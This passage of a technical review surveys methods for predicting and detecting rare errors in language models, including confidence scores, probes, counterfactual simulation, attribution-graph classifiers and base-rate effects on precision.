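The bag-of-heuristics and interference accounts explain why errors are possible. When a model adds up many imprecise signals, the total can favor a wrong answer. But neither account implies that errors must be frequent. Llama3-70B also seems to use a bag of heuristics, and it gets 99% of subtractions and multiplications right.

Neither account identifies the failing prompts in advance. We could add up every component's support for every possible answer, but that requires running the model, and the total is just the model's output. To predict a failure, we would need to know from the numbers in the prompt alone which neurons will respond too weakly or respond when they shouldn't. The failure analysis by Nikankin and colleagues doesn't provide this, because the prompts the model answered correctly and the ones it got wrong both had plenty of neurons that should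 have helped.

Anyone can calculate the carry potential from the digits before running the model, so it does predict errors, but only as a probability. Even when the potential is exactly a whole number, the formula gives an error probability of about 50%. The "noise" also needs explaining. At temperature 0 the model nearly always gives the same answer to the same sum, so the noise must mostly represent unidentified properties of the input. A good way to look for them would be to compare sums the model gets right with sums it gets wrong at the same carry potential.

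*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers a rival explanation. It attributes errors to imprecise attention when the input contains many similar tokens, and gives a formula that matches observed error rates in several tasks. But several explanations could match the same overall rate and still disagree about individual prompts. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) takes a more useful approach to choosing between explanations. It measures how well each of several candidate explanations of how models compare quantities predicts a model's behavior.

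The same method could test explanations of rare arithmetic errors, as long as it scores errors separately from right answers. Each explanation would have to predict, from the digits alone, which sums the model will get wrong and what wrong answers it will give. This is harder than detecting an error from the model's internal activity, as *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) tries to do, because that activity may already contain the wrong answer.

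## Predicting which inputs will fail

The carry potential shows which additions are at risk before the model runs, but few tasks have a quantity like it. For most tasks, researchers run the model at least partway and predict errors from its computation, usually without needing to know the right answer. Their methods range from reading the model's confidence to checking whether its usual mechanism worked.

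### Confidence as a baseline

The simplest warning sign is that the model assigns a low probability to its own answer. A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when it assigns its answer a probability of 90%.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) measured how well confidence predicts errors by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On indirect object identification (IOI), which the model got right 98% of the time, the best confidence score had an AUC of 0.935 for distinguishing errors from correct answers. On four other tasks, the best AUCs were between 0.68 and 0.84.

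Low confidence predicts errors because errors tend to have small margins, but it can't show which near ties the model gets wrong. If only the two names count, the model's confidence is the same whether the logit for "Courtney" is 0.1 above or 0.1 below the logit for "Sara". Confidence also misses errors where the model gives the wrong answer a high probability.

A model's logits can contain information that its answers don't show. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model said yes every time. The gap between its logits for "yes" and "no" was usually larger when the conclusion was valid (AUC 0.887), but all the gaps were shifted too far toward "yes". Subtracting a constant fitted on other logical structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

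A probe on the same model's internal activity reached 0.964, which is 0.076 higher than the logits alone. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the gain was only 0.008. Anyone who reports that a probe can predict errors should therefore check whether the logits predict them equally well.

Errors can also be predicted before the model answers, using the probabilities it assigns to the words of the input. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025) tested this on idioms, metaphors and similar expressions in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*. For each token $t_i$, they calculated the surprisal, $-\log_2 P(t_i\mid t_{<i})$, and other measures such as the model's uncertainty about the next token, then trained a classifier to predict errors from these measures. It did better than a classifier that used only the average likelihood of the input, which on some datasets caught none of the errors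 made by several models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The improvement was largest for small models, which make more errors.

### Probes trained on right and wrong answers

A probe can learn to predict errors from a model's internal activity if researchers train it on examples of both right and wrong answers. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* did this with Gemma 2 2B on sums of two three-digit numbers. One version of its error detector uses two probes at the equals sign. One probe reads the first digit that the model is about to write, and the other reads what that digit should be. If the two digits differ, the detector predicts an error.

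In the later layers, most versions of the detector were over 90% accurate on a set in which half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 80–90% when the sums were steps in a word problem. Detectors trained only on plain sums were still about 85% accurate on these steps, so the model seems to represent the numbers similarly in both settings.

The probe that reads the correct digit might have been doing the addition itself. To check, the researchers trained probes to read the two numbers being added. These probes were 88–100% accurate at layer 5, but no probe could read the correct sum well until much later layers. The later layers therefore seem to supply some information about the right answer, even when the model gives a wrong one.

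A probe may also learn to recognize hard questions instead of errors. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted, before a model wrote any code, whether it would solve each of 444 programming tasks. The probe's AUC was 0.881, but prompt length alone gave 0.657. *HARISSA* (2026) trained a classifier only on the text of the questions. The classifier scored 0.74 on a set of varied reasoning tasks and 0.53 on medical questions, where success depended more on whether the model had learned a particular fact.

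Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question removes the effect of question difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that a model's internal activity early in its reasoning added little to a prediction based on difficulty across different questions, but still helped separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

Villuri and colleagues found that, for free-form answers, ten simple features of the visible text predicted errors at least as well as probes did.

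A detector that works by recognizing hard questions should help less with rare errors. IOI prompts, for example, all look about equally easy. Probes also need many examples of errors. The arithmetic study used 800 sums, half of them wrong. Collecting 400 IOI errors from GPT-2 small would take about 45,000 prompts, and collecting 400 errors that occur once in 10,000 inputs would take about four million. Aghzal and colleagues didn't have this problem when predicting web agents' invented page elements, because a third of the actions were errors.

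### Checking whether the usual mechanism worked

Huang and colleagues propose a method that starts from a known account of how the model gets a task right, then checks whether the model did the same thing on a new input. The method needs no examples of errors.

In their account of IOI, the model works out whether the name it should give came first or second in the sentence, then outputs the name in that position. The position is a causal variable, meaning an intermediate result that determines the answer. To locate it in the model's activity, they use a method called distributed alignment search:

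1. Take two sentences that the model completes correctly. In the base sentence, Anna and Ben go to the shop and Ben gives a bone, so the answer is the first name, "Anna". In the source sentence, Tom and Lucy go to the park and Tom gives a ball, so the answer is the second name, "Lucy".
2. Run the model on the base sentence, but replace part of its activity with the same part from the source run.
3. Check the output. If the copied part carries the position and nothing else, the model should now answer "Ben", the second name in the base sentence.
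4. Adjust which part to copy until this works for as many pairs as possible.

The expected answer, "Ben", is not the right answer to either sentence, so the method can distinguish the position from the name itself. The part that gets copied is a small set of directions. If these are the rows of a matrix $Q$, at right angles to each other and of length one, the new activity is

$$r_{\text{new}}=r_{\text{base}}+Q^\top Q\,(r_{\text{source}}-r_{\text{base}})$$

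The share of pairs that give the expected answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

To test a new sentence $x$, Huang and colleagues transplant its position value into $k$ verified sentences $b_1,\ldots,b_k$ that the model gets right. They call this counterfactual simulation. With $v$ for the position that the new sentence should carry, the score is

$$f(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k \mathbf 1\big[\hat y(b_i\leftarrow x)=\text{the name in position } v \text{ of } b_i\big]$$

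Suppose the model answered the new sentence with the second name in that sentence. If the transplant makes the model give the second name in 19 of 20 verified sentences, the new sentence clearly carried the value "second", and the answer is probably right. If the transplant does this in only 11, the model may have reached its answer in some other way, so the method would rate the answer as suspicious.

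How impressive a high score is depends on whether $v$ comes from the model's answer, as it does here, or from the new sentence. On IOI, taking $v$ from the sentence means supplying the right answer, and anyone who has the right answer can find every error by comparing it with the model's output.

### How well this worked

Huang and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, then changed details of each task in two ways that shouldn't affect the answers but made the model less accurate. The table shows one change per task. Each cell gives the AUC before and after the change, using the better version of the confidence and simulation methods each time. The probe reads the last token of the prompt.

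| Task and change | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? New currency format | 0.804 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| IOI. Names from another language | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| Recalling facts. Prompt in another language | 0.836 → 0.908 | 0.895 → 0.808 | 0.924 → 0.939 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU). Distracting text | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.785 → 0.810 |
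| Following an instruction. Longer prompt | 0.682 → 0.931 | 0.940 → 0.830 | 0.919 → 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in 8 of the 10 changed settings, but it had no advantage on the original MMLU questions. Those questions cover 57 subjects and have little in common beyond their multiple-choice format, so the researchers had only a very incomplete account of how the model answers them.

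The IOI result is the most relevant to rare errors, because the model made few mistakes on that task and the account of its mechanism is detailed. It also suggests that findings about typical behavior can be informative about individual failures. This is compatible with the low error agreement that Zhang and colleagues measured for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, because knowing how a model succeeds may be enough to detect that something went wrong on an input, but not what.

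Every test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. This balance doesn't inflate the AUC, which compares one error with one correct answer at a time. But the AUC doesn't measure how many false alarms there would be when correct answers far outnumber errors, as they do on a task with 98% accuracy.

### A test on computer code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, applied these methods to the new problem of predicting when a model misjudges whether a program is correct. They had two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write programs and then answer "yes" or "no" to whether each program was correct. They found the directions in each model's activity that represent this verdict by transplanting activity between programs that the model had judged correctly. They then tested counterfactual simulation and a value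 probe, which takes less compute and measures how clearly those directions indicate "yes" or "no".

With detectors trained on one programming language and tested on another, both methods had an average AUC of 0.728 for Qwen3-Coder, compared with 0.668 for an ordinary probe and 0.643 for confidence. Value probes on random sets of directions scored only 0.48 to 0.61, so the located directions mattered. On gpt-oss, neither method was significantly better than the best alternative.

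Detectors transferred less well between types of programming task. Those trained on Qwen3-Coder's verdicts about algorithm puzzles scored between 0.45 and 0.49 on practical tasks, slightly worse than guessing. When trained on practical tasks and tested on algorithm puzzles, the two mechanism-based methods scored 0.68 and 0.70, about the same as confidence.

Most of the successful predictions came from identifying problems on which the model's verdicts were unreliable. When Campos and colleagues compared right and wrong verdicts about the same problem in a new language, all the trained methods for Qwen3-Coder scored about 0.62. These models also judge code poorly, with a balanced accuracy of 57% to 74%, so their errors are not rare.

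The study also shows that directions can control an answer without predicting whether it is right. In some layers of gpt-oss, transplanting the located directions produced the intended verdict over 90% of the time, but a value probe on the same directions predicted errors in another language with an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.58. Huang and colleagues saw something similar in some early layers. They think the model computes the variable easily in those layers, whether or not its final answer is right. If an error arises later, the variable will look normal.

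### Classifying attribution graphs

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, use more of the model's internal structure. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), checks each step that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct writes while solving a problem:

1. Replace the model's MLP layers with transcoders.
2. Build an attribution graph for the step.
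3. Keep the most influential parts of the graph and summarize them as a list of numbers, such as how many features are active, how strongly, in which layers, and how densely they connect.
4. Give these numbers to a classifier trained on steps labeled right or wrong.

CRV was compared with ten other methods, including confidence scores and ordinary probes. The table shows AUC on logic expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K word problems.

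| Test task | Best other method | CRV trained on the same task | CRV trained on arithmetic | CRV trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| GSM8K | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

CRV outperformed every other method on each task when its training included that task. But the version trained on arithmetic did worse on GSM8K than the best of the other methods, even though GSM8K also requires arithmetic. The signs of an error therefore seem to differ between tasks, so a classifier trained on one task may miss errors on another.

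Measures of the graph's shape contributed the least, although the method's name suggests that shape is what matters. Leaving them out lowered the AUC on arithmetic from 0.925 to 0.909, while leaving out the strength and influence of individual features lowered it to 0.883.

These graphs come from the end of each step, when the model has already written its answer, so CRV mostly detects errors after they happen. With graphs from just before each step, the AUC on arithmetic was 0.86. That is still higher than any other method's score, so much of the information was available in advance.

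Building a graph for every step also takes a lot of computation. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) note in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* that this approach is limited to short reasoning. They reduce the computation by tracing only a few informative words in each sentence, though they aim to detect written reasoning that doesn't reflect what the model computed, not to detect wrong answers.

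### From a flag to a repair

Zhao and colleagues also used CRV to investigate individual errors. Given the expression (7*((5+9)+7)), the model correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7, and got 105 instead of 147. CRV flagged the multiplication step, and the classifier's most important inputs pointed to an unusually active feature in the last layer that was associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to zero and reran the model from that point, it added 7 to 14, multiplied the result by 7 and got 147.

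In another case, the model evaluated (-(5+(4*9))) as −42. Amplifying a multiplication feature led it to the right answer, −41.

Both repairs show that multiplication features affected what the model wrote. But a feature in the last layer is very close to the output, so suppressing it may do little more than make "multiply" less likely. We still wouldn't know why the feature was active too early. A useful comparison would be ((7*(5+9))+7), where multiplying 7 by 14 is the right second step. If the feature is equally active there, we would need to explain why the model didn't take the brackets into account.

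### Why good detectors raise so many false alarms

A detector's usefulness depends heavily on how rare the errors are. Let $\pi$ be the base rate, $t$ the share of errors that the detector flags, and $f$ the share of correct answers that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are real errors, called precision, is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

The arithmetic probes show how much the reliability of a detector's flags depends on the error rate. In a test on 685 word-problem steps, about half of them wrong, one detector flagged 178 errors and 22 correct steps, so 89% of its flags were right. If it flagged the same share of errors and the same share of correct steps on a task with a 1% error rate, only about 8% of its flags would be right.

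Zhao and colleagues kept the natural error rates in their tests, and they report how many correct steps CRV flags when it is set to catch 95% of the errors. The formula then gives the precision:

| Task | Steps that are errors | Correct steps flagged | Flags that are errors | Errors among randomly chosen steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.2% | 79% | 1 in 417 | 1 in 500 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 37% | 1 in 33 | 1 in 83 |
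| GSM8K | 6.6% | 80% | 1 in 13 | 1 in 15 |

On the logic task, checking the flagged steps would be hardly more efficient than checking steps at random, even though the AUC is 0.76. The test set contained only about 50 logic errors, so the exact figure is uncertain.

A detector is more precise if we let it miss more errors. Averaged over all detection rates, CRV's precision on arithmetic was 29%, compared with 1.2% for choosing steps at random. On the logic task, its average precision was only about 1%.

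If an error occurs once in 10,000 inputs, a detector that catches 95% of these errors must flag no more than about one in 10,500 correct answers for half of its flags to be right. On arithmetic, CRV flagged more than one in three correct answers, about 3,900 times that rate. If we accept nine false alarms for every error caught, the detector could flag about one in 1,170 correct answers.

When errors are rare enough, most of a detector's flags can be false alarms even if its AUC is 0.999. Suppose its scores for errors and for correct answers follow bell curves of equal width. At that AUC, it could catch 95% of errors while flagging about 0.32% of correct answers. If 2% of answers are errors, as on Llama's IOI prompts, 86% of its flags would be right, but if only one in 10,000 is an error, 3% would be. For half its flags to be right at that lower rate, while still catching 95% of errors, it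 would need an AUC of about 0.99993.

Showing that a detector is this good would also take a lot of data. By the rule of three, we would need about 31,600 correct answers with no false alarms to be confident that it flags fewer than one correct answer in 10,500. Measuring the share of errors it catches would require about 100 errors, which would take about a million inputs to find.

A detector with many false alarms can still be worth using if flags are quick to check. In a million answers with 100 errors, the detector with an AUC of 0.999 would raise about 3,300 flags and catch 95 of the errors. A person or a slower program could check those 3,300 answers instead of a million. But if a program changes flagged answers automatically, it must rarely spoil a correct one. In the arithmetic study, asking the model to redo the flagged steps fixed at most 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%), and the best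 prompts left all 22 correct steps unchanged.

### Predicting an error and explaining it

A predictor can work without explaining anything. For example, the length of a prompt helps predict whether a model's program will fail, but a long prompt may not cause the failure. An explanation can also be informative without predicting new errors, as with the effect of "bone" on GPT-2 small.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "prediction". In machine learning, a prediction is a system's output for a given input, such as a detector's score. In science, it is what a theory implies should happen under stated conditions, and the result counts for or against the theory. The paper argues that interpretability should aim for the scientific kind, so that researchers could use a model's internal structure to find likely failures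 before anyone sees them.

Their example is a hypothetical translation model whose training data includes only male doctors. Researchers might notice that its features for profession and gender overlap, and predict that it will mistranslate sentences about female doctors. Lee and colleagues rated four types of interpretability method on whether the methods' claims can be proved wrong, can be reproduced, and predict new behavior. None clearly met all three standards.

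Some recent studies derive predictions from a proposed mechanism. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) predicts that when a model outputs the wrong one of several candidates, the right one should still be readable from its final layer. A probe identified it 73.9% of the time in one test, 37 times as often as chance. This supports the idea that the model had the information but didn't use it. However, the prediction describes what happens inside a failing run and doesn't identify which runs will fail.

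Villuri and colleagues come closer to predicting the failures themselves. If a model wrongly says yes because its logits are shifted, its accuracy under any wording of the question should depend on the size of the shift. Across 90 combinations of model, wording and answer labels, they found a rank correlation of −0.93 between shift and accuracy. But such a shift can make a model fail on half of all inputs, so the result concerns a frequent, systematic error.

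Campos and colleagues gave mechanism-based predictors a fairly demanding test by applying them to new languages and tasks. But these predictors rely on the model's activity on each input and don't identify in advance what kind of program the model will misjudge.

A prospective test for rare errors would have researchers write down their predictions before running the model on the inputs in question. For the "bone" mechanism, it could work as follows:

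1. Choose 100 objects that no earlier study used. On ten sentences for each object, measure how much the object weakens the signal that steers GPT-2 small away from the repeated name.
2. Use these measurements to rank the objects by how many errors they should cause, and record the ranking.
3. Run the model on 1,000 new sentences for each object and count the errors. At the usual rate, there would be about nine per object.
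4. Compare the ranking with one based only on the average margins from the original ten sentences.

The comparison in step 4 matters because a few margins might predict the errors equally well without any knowledge of the mechanism. If the mechanism-based ranking did better, that would be good evidence that the explanation applies beyond the errors researchers used to find it. If it did no better than chance, the mechanism might still explain the original errors, but something else would determine which objects cause them.
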